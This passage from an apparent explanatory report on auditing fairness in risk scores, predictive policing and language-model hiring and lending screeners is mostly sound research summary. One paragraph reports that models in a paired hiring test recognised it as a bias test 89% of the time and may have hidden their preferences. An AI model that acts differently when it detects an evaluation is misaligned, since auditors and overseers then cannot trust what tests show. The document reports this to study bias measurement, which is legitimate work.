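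On the scale for violent crime, the two kinds of comparison conflict. The false positive rate was 47% for Black men and 29% for White men, but Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely than White men with equal scores to be arrested for a violent offence. Equalizing false positive rates would mean lowering Black men's scores, while making equal scores correspond to equal arrest rates would mean raising them.

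PATTERN's separate scoring by sex seems to have worked better than COMPAS's single scale. Men and women with medium PATTERN scores reoffended at similar rates (58.9% and 55.8%), although a gap remained among those with high scores (77.5% and 69.7%). The National Institute of Justice calls racial differences its leading concern about PATTERN. It hopes that using new convictions instead of new arrests will reduce them, but in 2024 it did not know when the conviction data would be available.

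### When arrests stand in for crimes

All these audits measure arrests, so people who commit crimes without getting caught count as not having reoffended. If two groups of 1,000 behave identically and a tool treats them identically, but police catch 80% of new offenders in one group and 50% in the other, the audits will record more reoffending in the first group.

| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
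|---|---|---|
| Commit a new crime | 400 | 400 |
| Flagged, commit a new crime | 240 | 240 |
| Flagged, commit no crime | 120 | 120 |
| New arrests | 320 | 200 |
| New arrests among those flagged | 192 | 120 |
| True precision | 67% | 67% |
| Precision measured by arrests | 53% | 33% |
| True false positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate measured by arrests | 25% | 30% |

Measuring reoffending by arrests can make a risk score look biased against a lightly policed group. If police are more likely to catch Black offenders than White ones, arrest data make a score look fairer to Black defendants than it is. COMPAS's nearly equal precision would then hide a real gap, and PATTERN's overprediction for Black men would be larger than 6.6 points. This assumes that being flagged is unrelated to the chance of getting caught, which may not hold in practice.

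Some researchers have argued that forcing a risk score to satisfy a fairness rule makes it less accurate, so courts release more people who go on to offend. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reply that this accuracy is measured by agreement with arrest records, which are themselves biased.

To illustrate their point, suppose a court can detain 200 people from the two groups above and knows only each person's group. Going by arrest rates, it should detain all 200 from the heavily policed group, because 64 of them would otherwise be arrested again, compared with 52 if it detained 100 from each group. The fairer choice appears to prevent 12 fewer arrests, but the court prevents 80 crimes either way.

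The conclusion depends on the groups offending at equal rates, which arrest data can't establish. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say that no reliable figures exist on who commits crimes, which undermines confident claims of equal rates as much as claims of unequal ones. They also find that common models, such as logistic regression, amplify the racial bias in the COMPAS dataset, and that fairness constraints can make predictions of violent crime more accurate. The dataset is ProPublica's file of people whom the finished tool had already scored, although they call it COMPAS's training data. The amplification finding is therefore better evidence about models trained on that file than about how Northpointe built COMPAS.

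### People who stay in jail

Bail tools raise the same problem as refused loans, because a defendant whom a judge keeps in jail has no chance to reoffend. Leaving these people out can distort a comparison between races. If judges release Black defendants only when something outside the score suggests that they are safe, the released Black defendants will reoffend less than their scores predict. The tool will then seem to overpredict reoffending among Black defendants, even if it is accurate for all Black defendants.

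The economists David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull correct for this by using differences between judges. In New York City, the court's rota assigns bail cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The economists measure how outcomes change from strict judges to lenient ones, then extend the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. The figures below are invented and describe defendants of one race.

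| | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Trend extended to full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants released | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Of those released, share who reoffend | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| Of those released, share flagged who reoffend | 7% | 12% | 17% |

The tool scores everyone, so the auditor knows what share of all defendants it flagged. Suppose it flagged 40% of defendants, and 17% of defendants were flagged and would reoffend. The remaining 23% were flagged but would not reoffend. Dividing that 23% by the 75% of all defendants who would not reoffend gives a false positive rate of 31%. Among the people the lenient judge released, 30% were flagged, 12% were flagged and reoffended, and 80% did not reoffend. An auditor who looked only at this group would get a rate of (30 − 12)/80, or 22.5%. The auditor repeats the calculation for all defendants of each race and compares the corrected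 rates.

The method assumes that judges differ only in how readily they release people and that the trend continues beyond the most lenient judge. It is most convincing when some judges already release nearly everyone. It does not account for crimes that never lead to an arrest. The PATTERN validation largely avoids the problem of missing outcomes for detained people because it follows prisoners after their release.

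### Comparing neighbourhoods in Baltimore

Predictive policing software scores places instead of people, so the auditor has to compare neighbourhoods. Suppose a city's mostly Black neighbourhoods have 60% of its residents and 75% of its crime, and the software sends them 70% of patrols. They get 1.56 times as many patrols per resident as the mostly White neighbourhoods, but only 0.78 times as many per crime. An auditor could call this over-policing based on patrols per resident, or under-protection based on patrols per crime.

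The comparison per crime is also partly circular, because police find more crime where they patrol. They record those crimes, the software predicts more crime in the same area, and the department sends more patrols there. In a 2016 simulation based on drug crime in Oakland, California, Kristian Lum and William Isaac found that such software would keep sending police to low-income and minority neighbourhoods.

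Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found a less uniform pattern. Feedback loops appeared again, but in some cases they sent a growing share of officers to White neighbourhoods. This happened with PredPol, a commercial system, and with a simpler method that maps the density of past crimes, when both were trained on all crimes recorded in 2018 and 2019. The types of crime in the data may explain part of the contrast with Oakland, since drug arrests depend heavily on where police choose to look. An auditor who tested only for excess patrols in Black neighbourhoods would have missed the shift towards White neighbourhoods in Baltimore.

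Semsar and colleagues also compared the software with hot spots policing, the older practice of sending officers wherever past crime was highest. Over the 300 days, predictive policing was both more accurate and less biased on average, but its bias grew faster, so a longer simulation might have reversed the result. They contrast their approach with a randomised trial that found no significant racial difference between arrests on days when software chose the patrol areas and arrests on days when human analysts did. The trial's reference was the analysts' existing practice, so if the analysts already over-policed Black neighbourhoods, software that did the same would have passed.

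### What auditors can see

ProPublica could run its audit because Florida's open-records laws gave it individual scores. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits with more limited access, using one model that predicts reoffending and another that predicts healthcare coverage. The auditor received summary statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. They found that common privacy protections, such as sharing fewer records or anonymising them, could make estimates from individual records unreliable, even for simple comparisons between groups.

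In a random sample of 100 people from the 7,214 in ProPublica's COMPAS data, an auditor would expect about 25 Black and 21 White defendants who did not reoffend. The gap in false positive rates in the full data is 21 percentage points, but the sample's 95% interval would extend about 27 points on either side of the estimate, so the auditor usually couldn't rule out equal rates. With 1,000 people, the margin would be about 8 points.

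Summary counts can be more useful than a small sample. The eight counts for Black and White defendants are enough to calculate every rate in the dispute. Zaccour and colleagues note that an organisation can protect privacy by adding a little random noise to such counts without changing them much, though the noise matters more for small groups, such as the 11 Native Americans in the COMPAS data. Counts also limit an audit to the groups that were counted separately. Hamilton needed individual records to study Hispanic defendants because ProPublica's published tables did not separate them.

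Zaccour and colleagues attribute disputes like the one over COMPAS largely to poor access, and think better access could prevent them. Access to the formula might have settled how COMPAS uses age. But Northpointe, Flores and colleagues, and ProPublica all used the same defendants' records and still disagreed about which defendants to compare.

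## Experiments that change only the applicant's group

ProPublica and Northpointe could disagree about which defendants to compare because the Black and White defendants in Broward County had different records. An auditor who can submit applications to a system can avoid this problem with a paired test, also called a correspondence test or audit study. The auditor submits the same application twice, once with a name common among White people and once with a name common among Black people. The reference is the same application with another name, so differences in qualifications can't explain a difference in the result.

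Suppose the auditor submits $n$ pairs. Let $W$ be the number of pairs in which only the White-named version advances, and $B$ the number in which only the Black-named version does. Pairs with the same result for both names cancel out, so the gap is

$$\frac{W - B}{n}$$

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo 24,024 pairs of applications, each with a White-named and a Black-named version. The model advanced only the White-named version in 953 pairs and only the Black-named version in 443, a gap of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. If the name made no difference, the model would be equally likely to advance either version in each of these 1,396 pairs. The observed split is more than 13 standard errors from an even one.

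Because the auditor chooses the names, they need no proxy for race, and they can create as many files as a small intersectional group requires. But *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) points out that the test detects only disparate treatment. If a tool applied the diploma rule from *Griggs*, the paired gap would be zero, because a neutral rule applies equally to both versions of a file.

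In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, on a scale from 1 to 5, before running a paired test. When only a 5 counted as selection, Black and Hispanic applicants had higher selection rates than White applicants. When a 4 was enough, White applicants had the higher rate, and when a 3 was enough, the rates were nearly equal. Many of these estimates were imprecise, and none could show whether a gap arose because the model treated the groups differently or because the applicants themselves differed.

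The paired test answers that question but misses other ways race can affect a score. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signals from the real applications, the impact ratios hardly changed. A simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately from the remaining text. A screening model could therefore give no weight to names and still score applicants lower for a job history or way of speaking associated with their group.

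### 83,000 applications to large employers

The largest recent example of the method tested employers rather than software. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent 83,643 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively White name and one distinctively Black name. A first name counted as distinctive if more than 90% of people with that name were of one race.

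Because an employer might notice two identical résumés, the researchers drew each applicant's school, work history and other details at random. The Black-named and White-named applications were therefore alike on average, though the two applications in any pair could differ.

Employers contacted 25.1% of the White-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named applicants within 30 days, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The impact ratio of 0.92 passes the four-fifths rule, but disparate treatment is unlawful even when the average gap is small.

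The average also hides large differences between companies. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, with the expected share of false findings limited to 5%. Men and women had nearly equal contact rates overall, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

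Some of these employers may have used screening software. But the gaps varied little between the outside systems that ran the companies' hiring websites, so Kline and colleagues think algorithms are unlikely to explain the differences between companies.

### Language models as screeners

Paired tests are easier to run on a language model than on an employer. The auditor can submit each version of a file as a separate request, so the model never has both versions at once, and they can be identical apart from the name.

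*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers so that software can find the résumés closest to a job description. It counted the closest 10% as selected. Other studies asked models for a judgement directly. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asked for a score out of 100. Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no on whether to offer a phone screen. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) asked for ratings from 1 to 5, yes-or-no decisions and rankings of four candidates.

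| Audit | Models | Files | Signal | Reference | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 | 554 résumés, 120 names | First name | Equal shares for each group | White names preferred in 85% of tests, Black names in 9% |
| Gaebler and colleagues | 8 | 801 applications, 8 versions each | Name, pronouns, title | White people; men | Women and minority candidates generally rated moderately higher |
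| An and colleagues | 5 | About 361,000 résumés | Name | White men | GPT-3.5: Black women +0.38 points, White women +0.22, Black men −0.30 |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 | 24,024 pairs per model | Name | White people | From 2.12 points in favour of White names to 3.01 in favour of Black names |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 | 480 files in each of three fields | Name | White people | No gap significant after correction |

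The results are on different scales. Wilson and Caliskan ran one test for each of three models in nine occupations, and their 85% is the share of tests in which White names did significantly better, not the size of their advantage. They also found that White men did better than Black men in all 27 tests. Vohra and Ravikiran found that Black names lowered the share of hiring files the models shortlisted by only 0.2 percentage points, with 56% shortlisted overall.

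### Why the direction changes

The model's training is one likely reason for the disagreement. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5 was the only model from 2023 and the only one that significantly favoured White names. Every later model either favoured Black names or showed no clear gap. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had a gap of 0.14 points. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers' efforts to correct bias after the initial training may have produced a slight preference for women and minority candidates.

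But a single 2023 model is little evidence about a whole generation, and GPT-3.5's results varied across audits. It favoured White and male names in the test by Gao and colleagues, but women and minority candidates in the test by Gaebler and colleagues. In the test by An and colleagues, it favoured Black and White women but gave Black men lower scores than White men. OpenAI updated the model between some of these tests. The tasks also differed. One audit gave the model a short profile and the bare details of a job posting, while another gave it a full résumé and an interview transcript.

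Gao and colleagues also conclude that GPT-3.5's gap was larger than the 1.6-point gap they cite from the experiment on employers. But Kline and colleagues report the employers' gap as 2.1 points, so the model's gap was about the same as the employers'.

The choice of names alone can reverse the result. Wilson and Caliskan first used White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the relative sizes of the two populations. With these names, the three models favoured White applicants. With equally common names, the same models favoured Black names in 52% of tests and White names in 22%. An auditor who reported only one set would miss this reversal. The first set is more like a real applicant pool, while the second comes closer to separating race from how often a name appeared in the models' training data.

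*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes work by Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts to compare different cues for the same group. They found that the size and direction of the measured bias depended on the cue.

Results also depend on the task. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked models for advice about a named person, such as in a car negotiation. The advice was least advantageous for Black women's names, whereas GPT-3.5 gave Black women the highest scores when it screened résumés. These findings are compatible, because a model can associate a name with a lower price for a car and still give a job applicant with that name a higher score.

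Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the format of the question could explain the conflict. In an earlier study of charitable aid, models had favoured minority claimants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. This reversal did not appear in hiring, lending or medical triage. Black candidates' hiring ratings were 0.047 points higher than White candidates' on the five-point scale, about half the advantage in the charity study. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In a larger follow-up on hiring, the data ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one in the charity study. The lending and triage data were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size.

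The order of the candidates had at least as much effect as their race. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, about twice the largest effect of any group on rank, although the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

Models can also recognise a paired test. When four candidates had files that were identical except for their names, the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study ranked all four equally every time. Asked later what such a request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The models may have been hiding their preferences, but they also gave equal ranks to candidates who differed only in a hobby, and equal ranks are the correct answer for identical files. To get informative rankings, the researchers also varied the candidates' qualifications and balanced them across races. Only 2% of the models' descriptions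 then mentioned a bias test.

That variation can make differences between applications look like effects of the name, which paired tests are supposed to prevent. In one check on the wording of the instructions, Black names appeared to lose 0.32 rating points, but the applications with Black names in that subset happened to be weaker. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the gap was 0.01 points.

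An auditor who compares only averages can miss effects that harm some applicants and help others in the same group. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found little or no average bias between groups of names when models had a clear job description. But one model, Nemotron, gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries by four models and found that names mainly affected the most extreme evaluative language.

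A model can also pass because it assesses applicants poorly. If it gives everyone about the same score, there will be almost no gap between groups. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested eight AI platforms and found that several that looked relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience.

### White men, a nameless file or every pair

Changing the reference only changes the sign of the gap when there are two names, but with four groups it changes what the auditor reports, even though the files are identical. The first column of figures below shows GPT-3.5's scores relative to White men, from VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), An and colleagues' summary of their own study. The study had no résumé without a name, so the last two columns use invented scores for one, either 0.5 points above White men or 0.4 below.

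| Group | Against White men | Against the highest group | Against a high-scoring nameless file | Against a low-scoring nameless file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | 0 | −0.12 | +0.78 |
| White women | +0.22 | −0.16 | −0.28 | +0.62 |
| White men | 0 | −0.38 | −0.50 | +0.40 |
| Black men | −0.30 | −0.68 | −0.80 | +0.10 |

With White men as the reference, the model favours women and penalises Black men, and the largest gap is 0.38 points. Across all six pairs of groups, the largest gap is 0.68 points, between Black women and Black men, and the second largest is 0.53, between White women and Black men. The first column shows neither of these gaps because neither pair includes White men.

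Comparing by race alone would hide most of these differences. If the four groups are equal in size, Black candidates average only 0.07 points below White candidates, because the high scores of Black women nearly offset the low scores of Black men.

These gaps are small on a 100-point scale, but they can affect who advances when an employer uses a cut-off. If an employer advances everyone who scores at least 80, about 35% of the résumés pass. According to VoxDev, the pass rate is then 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women than for White men, 1.4 points higher for White women and 1.4 points lower for Black men. With groups of equal size, the lowest impact ratio would be about 0.91, so the model would pass the four-fifths rule.

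A nameless baseline could show whether the model adds points for some names or deducts them for others. In the table, every group looks penalised when compared with the high-scoring nameless file and favoured when compared with the low-scoring one. *FAIRE* (2025) found something like the first pattern when it compared résumés carrying racial signals with the original versions. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, the original scored higher on average than the version for any racial group. Webster also found that some models penalised candidates for the presence of demographic signals.

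The nameless baseline helps explain a disparity but is less useful for deciding whether one exists. Real applicants have names, so a model that deducted one point from every named résumé would not disadvantage any applicant relative to another. A nameless résumé also isn't neutral, because its being unusual may affect the score and its remaining text may still reveal the applicant's race or sex.

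### Language models as underwriters

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, ran a similar experiment with real mortgage applications, either stating the applicant's race or signalling it through name and location. Several generations of language models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White applicants, especially for riskier loans. According to National Mortgage News' *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works*, an earlier version of the study found that Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than White applicants to have the same chance of approval from GPT-4, and about 30 points higher to get the same interest rate. Telling the models not to be biased reduced the disparities.

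Compared with White applicants, Black applicants face a 120-point penalty in the approval result. Using a file with no racial signal as the baseline might change that interpretation. Suppose GPT-4 approved half of such files at a credit score of 660. If it approved half of White applicants at 660 and half of Black applicants at 780, it would be stricter with Black applicants than with applicants of unknown race. If those scores were 540 for White applicants and 660 for Black applicants, it would be more lenient with White applicants, and correcting the bias by lowering the standard for everyone else could mean more risky loans. Bowen and colleagues found that race-blind recommendations correlated strongly with real lenders' decisions, so the race-blind file is a reasonable benchmark for a lender. Neither baseline shows how Hispanic or Asian applicants would fare.

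Vohra and Ravikiran included those groups and found no significant gap in lending after correction. They used newer models, but they also relied only on names, which are a weaker signal than a statement of the applicant's race.

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports how often the interest rate changed with the applicant's race, regardless of which group was charged more. The rate changed in 51% of cases in one experiment with a short prompt, and generally less often when the prompt included fuller financial information. The count would be the same whether the model charged Black applicants more in every case where the rates differed, or in only half of them and White applicants more in the rest.

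### Can an auditor change race and nothing else?

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu object to the idea behind these experiments. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) sets out their argument. To say that race caused a decision, an analyst must be able to change race and nothing else. But race is a social category, made up partly of facts and norms about names, education, neighbourhoods and work, so changing it also changes what those other facts mean. A degree from Howard, a historically Black university, may suggest something different about a White applicant than about a Black one, even though the line on the résumé is identical.

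*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) draws on Kohler-Hausmann to argue that when an analyst changes a person's race to create the reference, the attributes that race has shaped should change too. Suppose a lender requires an income of $50,000 and refuses a Black applicant who earns $46,000. The lender also refuses the same file with a White name, so a paired test finds no disparity. If the applicant would have earned $52,000 as a White person, a comparison that also adjusts income does find one. But this comparison requires an estimate of how race affected the applicant's income, which is much harder to establish than the effect of a name. It also counts disadvantages that the lender may not have caused, which brings it closer to disparate impact than to disparate treatment.

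Some defenders of causal tests reply that the cause is the decision-maker's perception of race, or a signal of race, and that an experimenter can change either. Mossé and colleagues instead reply that race is a higher-level description of many particular features. They give the example of a bird trained to peck at red objects. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its exact shade, yet the redness still causes the pecking. In the same way, they argue, race can cause a decision even though nobody can change it without changing some of the features that constitute it. The analyst still has to decide which features those are, and they accept that this is partly a moral judgement.

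An auditor can also make a narrower claim that doesn't require any theory of race. If a model advances a résumé with one name and rejects the same résumé with another, it responded to the name and so treated applicants differently for a reason unrelated to their qualifications. The Supreme Court described a similar test in *Bostock v. Clayton County*, its 2020 decision on sex discrimination, which involves changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes.

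A name can signal social class as well as race, because parents' income and education vary with the names they choose. Kline and colleagues checked for this by comparing contact rates across first names within each race and sex. They found no detectable differences, which suggests that employers were responding mainly to race. This result doesn't rule out class, since employers might associate all the distinctively Black names with lower incomes.

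The finding is also little evidence about language models, whose results can depend on how common a name is. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a name rarely signals only one attribute. An auditor could separate race from class by using Black and White names whose owners' parents had similar levels of education, or by stating the applicant's race outright, as Bowen and colleagues did in part of their experiment.

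## Arguments over which group should be the reference

An auditor of a language model can compare Black women's scores with White men's, with the highest-scoring group's or with the average, and every result will be correct. Which comparison to report depends partly on what the auditor thinks is wrong with a disparity. Harper, King and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities*, illustrate this with four groups of equal size whose smoking rates are 50%, 40%, 30% and 10%. The third group's rate then rises to 40%, and nothing else changes. They measure inequality as the groups' average distance from a reference rate, expressed as a percentage of that rate.

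| Reference | Before | After | Change in inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest smoking rate (10%) | 300% | 333% | Up 11.1% |
| Overall average (32.5%, then 35%) | 38.5% | 35.7% | Down 7.1% |

When the average is the reference, measured inequality falls even though more people smoke and nobody has quit. It falls only because the calculation divides by the average, which has gone up. On average, the groups are 12.5 percentage points from it both before and after. Harper and colleagues explain the fall by noting that the first two groups are now closer to the average, but the other two are further from it.

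Harper and colleagues conclude that an analyst who uses the average puts equality first, and accepts a fall in inequality that comes from making some groups worse off. An analyst who uses the best group's rate also cares how well people are doing. Harper and colleagues don't prefer either measure, but they want researchers to state the judgement behind their choice. *When the technical is also normative*, which deals with other health indices, gives a practical reason to state it. An analyst with several defensible measures may present the one that best supports a conclusion chosen in advance.

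### White applicants, or men, as the reference

The argument for using the historically favoured group as the reference rests on the law's purpose. Congress passed Title VII when employers like Duke Power were keeping Black workers out of jobs that they gave to White workers. An auditor who compares Black applicants with White applicants is checking whether this is still happening. If the reference is whichever group did best, the auditor may end up comparing Black applicants with Asian applicants, which addresses a different complaint from the one that led to the law.

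A measure that ignores which groups are already disadvantaged can also miss an important change. In 1965, smoking among American women was more common among those with more education, but by 1983 it was more common among those with less. Harper and colleagues calculated an index that accounts for the order of the groups, and it went from +0.07 to −0.07. The inequality was as large as before, but it now fell on women who were already worse off. An index based only on distance from the best group rose by about 20% and did not show the reversal.

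Critics reply that this choice treats White people and men as normal and everyone else as a deviation. Johfre and Freese (2021), in *Reconsidering the Reference Category*, examined tables of statistical results in two leading social science journals. White people were the reference group, or part of it, in 92% of the 132 tables that included race. Men were the reference in 76% of the 230 tables that included gender. Only about half of the race tables and a fifth of the gender tables stated the reference, so Johfre and Freese suspect that many researchers chose it out of habit.

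Their evidence that the habit does harm is indirect, because they cite an experiment that didn't involve regression tables or bias audits. In it, people who read that "girls are as good as boys at math" became more likely to think boys were better at it, apparently because the sentence made boys the standard.

Their practical objection is stronger. A table with White people as the reference usually gives a margin of error for the Black–White gap and the Asian–White gap, but a reader can't work out the margin for the Black–Asian gap. If the table covers both race and sex, with White men as the reference, it gives the figure for White men directly. The reader needs one calculation to get the figure for White women and two for Black women, so researchers who study disadvantage make the results about the most disadvantaged people the hardest to find.

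Johfre and Freese also question whether the favoured group's result is the right standard. A pay gap between men and women can arise because women are underpaid, men are overpaid, or both. The unexplained gap in the decomposition example had two correct answers because of the same ambiguity.

For race and sex, Johfre and Freese generally recommend using the group with the lowest value as the reference, so that every gap is positive. In the five-group hiring example, the auditor would report that the tool selected White applicants 1.19 times as often as Black applicants, which presents the disparity as an advantage for one group instead of a deficit in the other. But they make an exception when there is a theoretical reason to treat one group as the baseline. A defender of the White reference can claim that exception because the history of discrimination is such a reason. By Johfre and Freese's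 standards, an auditor who gives that reason, names the reference group and publishes every group's counts has answered most of the objection.

In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, by contrast, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) object to fairness rules that equalise some rate across groups, because such rules treat the groups as interchangeable and ignore the hierarchy among them. A rule that gives the same result when the Black and White groups are swapped doesn't account for the power one has held over the other. This is a stronger objection to the four-fifths rule than to using a White reference group.

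Hanna and colleagues want researchers to start from the harms that affected groups describe, and to justify the racial categories they use. They don't endorse a White reference. They asked one of the ProPublica reporters how Broward County had decided each defendant's race, and he didn't know. They suggest that, for studying discrimination, the race other people perceive may matter more than the race a person reports. Two auditors who both use "White" as the reference could be comparing Black defendants with different sets of people if one uses perceived race and the other uses reported race.

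### The group with the highest rate

The four-fifths rule compares every group with whichever group has the highest selection rate. White applicants are therefore the reference only when their rate is highest, and otherwise they can suffer adverse impact, as they did in four of the pymetrics positions. This is a strong reason to prefer the rule for anyone who thinks discrimination is equally wrong whoever suffers it.

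The main objection is that a small or unusual group can become the standard for everyone. In PwC's audit, that group was people of two or more races, who submitted under 5% of the applications. Harper and colleagues give both sides of a similar argument about size. One side is that if a group matters enough to be counted separately, its small size is no reason to care less about it. The other is that individual people matter, rather than groups. When an analyst gives every US county equal weight, each of the roughly 20,000 residents of Lamoille County, Vermont, counts 500 times as much as a resident of Los Angeles County.

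The argument for equal weight works better for focal groups than for reference groups. A low selection rate in a small group is a reason to look at how the tool treats that group, but a high rate is a much weaker reason to find fault with how the tool treats everyone else.

An unusual group can distort impact ratios even when chance plays no part. Suppose a hospital's screening tool selects 60% of nurses from every ethnic group except one, and 90% from that one because nearly all of its applicants came through an agency that had already interviewed them. Every other group then has an impact ratio of 0.67. The EEOC's Guidelines make an exception when special recruiting has made a group's applicants atypical. An auditor could apply the same reasoning to an atypical reference group and use the next highest rate, but this would require the kind of judgement that the rule was supposed to avoid.

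### The average

Johfre and Freese offer the option of comparing each group with the overall average instead of with a reference group. Each group, including the White group, then has its own figure above or below the average, and no group is set to zero.

In practice, a large group can still be the norm. Johfre and Freese cite a US survey in which people placed themselves on a ten-point social ladder. White respondents placed themselves 0.10 points above the average, but 0.28 points above everyone else. These figures imply that about 65% of the sample was White, so the average mostly reflected White respondents' answers. Other groups were still compared largely with White people, though less obviously. Because White respondents counted towards their own benchmark, their advantage over the average was only about a third of their advantage over everyone else. Johfre and Freese recognise this,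 and suggest comparing each group with everyone outside it when the groups differ greatly in size.

Using the average as the reference suits an auditor who wants to know which groups a system treats unusually and has no view about which group is treated properly. The average is harder to defend as a standard for how applicants should be treated. If a tool selects 20% of one group and 60% of another, the average may be 40%, but that doesn't make 40% the right rate for either group.

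### A fixed standard, and making the better-off worse off

A weakness of all these references is that the disparity can shrink without anyone in the focal group gaining. Broward County could have equalised COMPAS's false positive rates for Black and White defendants by randomly flagging another 318 White defendants who did not reoffend, which would have made no Black defendant better off. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of complaint the levelling-down objection and used it against the view that equality is valuable in itself.

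Harper and colleagues think that using the best group's rate as the reference reflects an unwillingness to level down. They note as an exception that the measure also improves if the best group gets worse. This exception is the most important case for an audit, because an employer or lender that fails the four-fifths rule can pass it by selecting fewer people from the top group, much as the lender's Model A improved its ratio mainly by approving fewer White applicants.

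The harm in narrowing a gap by making the better-off group worse off depends on what the system distributes. Harper and colleagues point out that income can move from rich to poor, but nobody can transfer health, so making healthy people sicker helps no one. Jobs are more like income. Suppose an employer has 100 vacancies and 200 applicants from each of two groups, and its tool picks 60 people from one group and 40 from the other. The impact ratio is 0.67. Raising it above 0.8 with the same applicants and vacancies means moving at least five jobs from the first group to the second, so someone gains each job the first group loses. Correct predictions are more like health, since making more mistakes about White defendants doesn't help Black defendants. Loans are somewhere between the two, because a lender can usually approve more people if it accepts the risk.

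A fixed standard removes the incentive to level down. If a county required a false positive rate of at most 20% for every group, flagging more White defendants could not help the county comply and might push their rate over the limit. Harper and colleagues describe an equivalent approach in health, measuring how far each group falls short of a desirable level. Himmelreich and colleagues' minimum accuracy is also a fixed standard.

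Someone then has to justify setting the limit at 20% rather than 10%, and can't do so from the data. A fixed standard can also allow large inequalities. If the minimum accuracy is 70%, a tool that is 71% accurate for one group and 99% accurate for another passes. Many people would still think the first group had a grievance, especially if the developer could have done better for them and didn't try.

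An auditor could object to some systems without computing or comparing group rates. Hanna and colleagues cite a study of 13 US jurisdictions with predictive policing. In nine of them, the software used data recorded while the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices.

Disparate impact law combines the two approaches, because the comparison between groups only determines whether an employer has to show that a requirement is related to the job. A large enough disparity entitles everyone to a relevant test, but not to a particular selection rate.

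### Majority plaintiffs and European comparators

Whether members of the reference group can themselves claim discrimination is partly a legal question. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) concerned Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman who worked for the department. In 2019 she applied for a management job, but the department gave it to a lesbian woman. It then demoted Ames and gave her old job to a gay man. The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit thought that Ames's evidence would ordinarily have been enough to pass the first stage of a discrimination claim, but it ruled against her because, as a member of a majority group, she also had to show "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. Statistics showing a pattern of such discrimination would have met this requirement.

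The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that extra requirement. Justice Jackson wrote that Title VII protects "any individual", whatever their group, and quoted the statement in *Griggs* that the Act forbids discriminatory preference "for any group, minority or majority". Even Ohio agreed at the hearing that the same standard should apply to everyone. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Ames had suffered discrimination.

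*Ames* weakens one argument for always using White people or men as the reference group, which is that their claims need less attention. White men can now bring disparate treatment claims on the same terms as anyone else nationwide, and an employer whose auditor never tests how a tool treats them has no warning of such a claim. The ruling doesn't establish which group auditors should use as the reference, and it didn't change the disparate impact doctrine that the Justice Department attacked a year later.

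The ruling is consistent with the historical argument, since a law can protect everyone equally even if it was a response to the treatment of particular groups. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund and five other organisations filed a brief urging the Court to reaffirm that Title VII protects all employees. The fund also worried about the case's effect on Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people, who face persistent barriers. Justice Thomas, by contrast, wrote separately that some of the country's largest employers had openly discriminated against people they regarded as members of "so-called majority groups", according to PBS.

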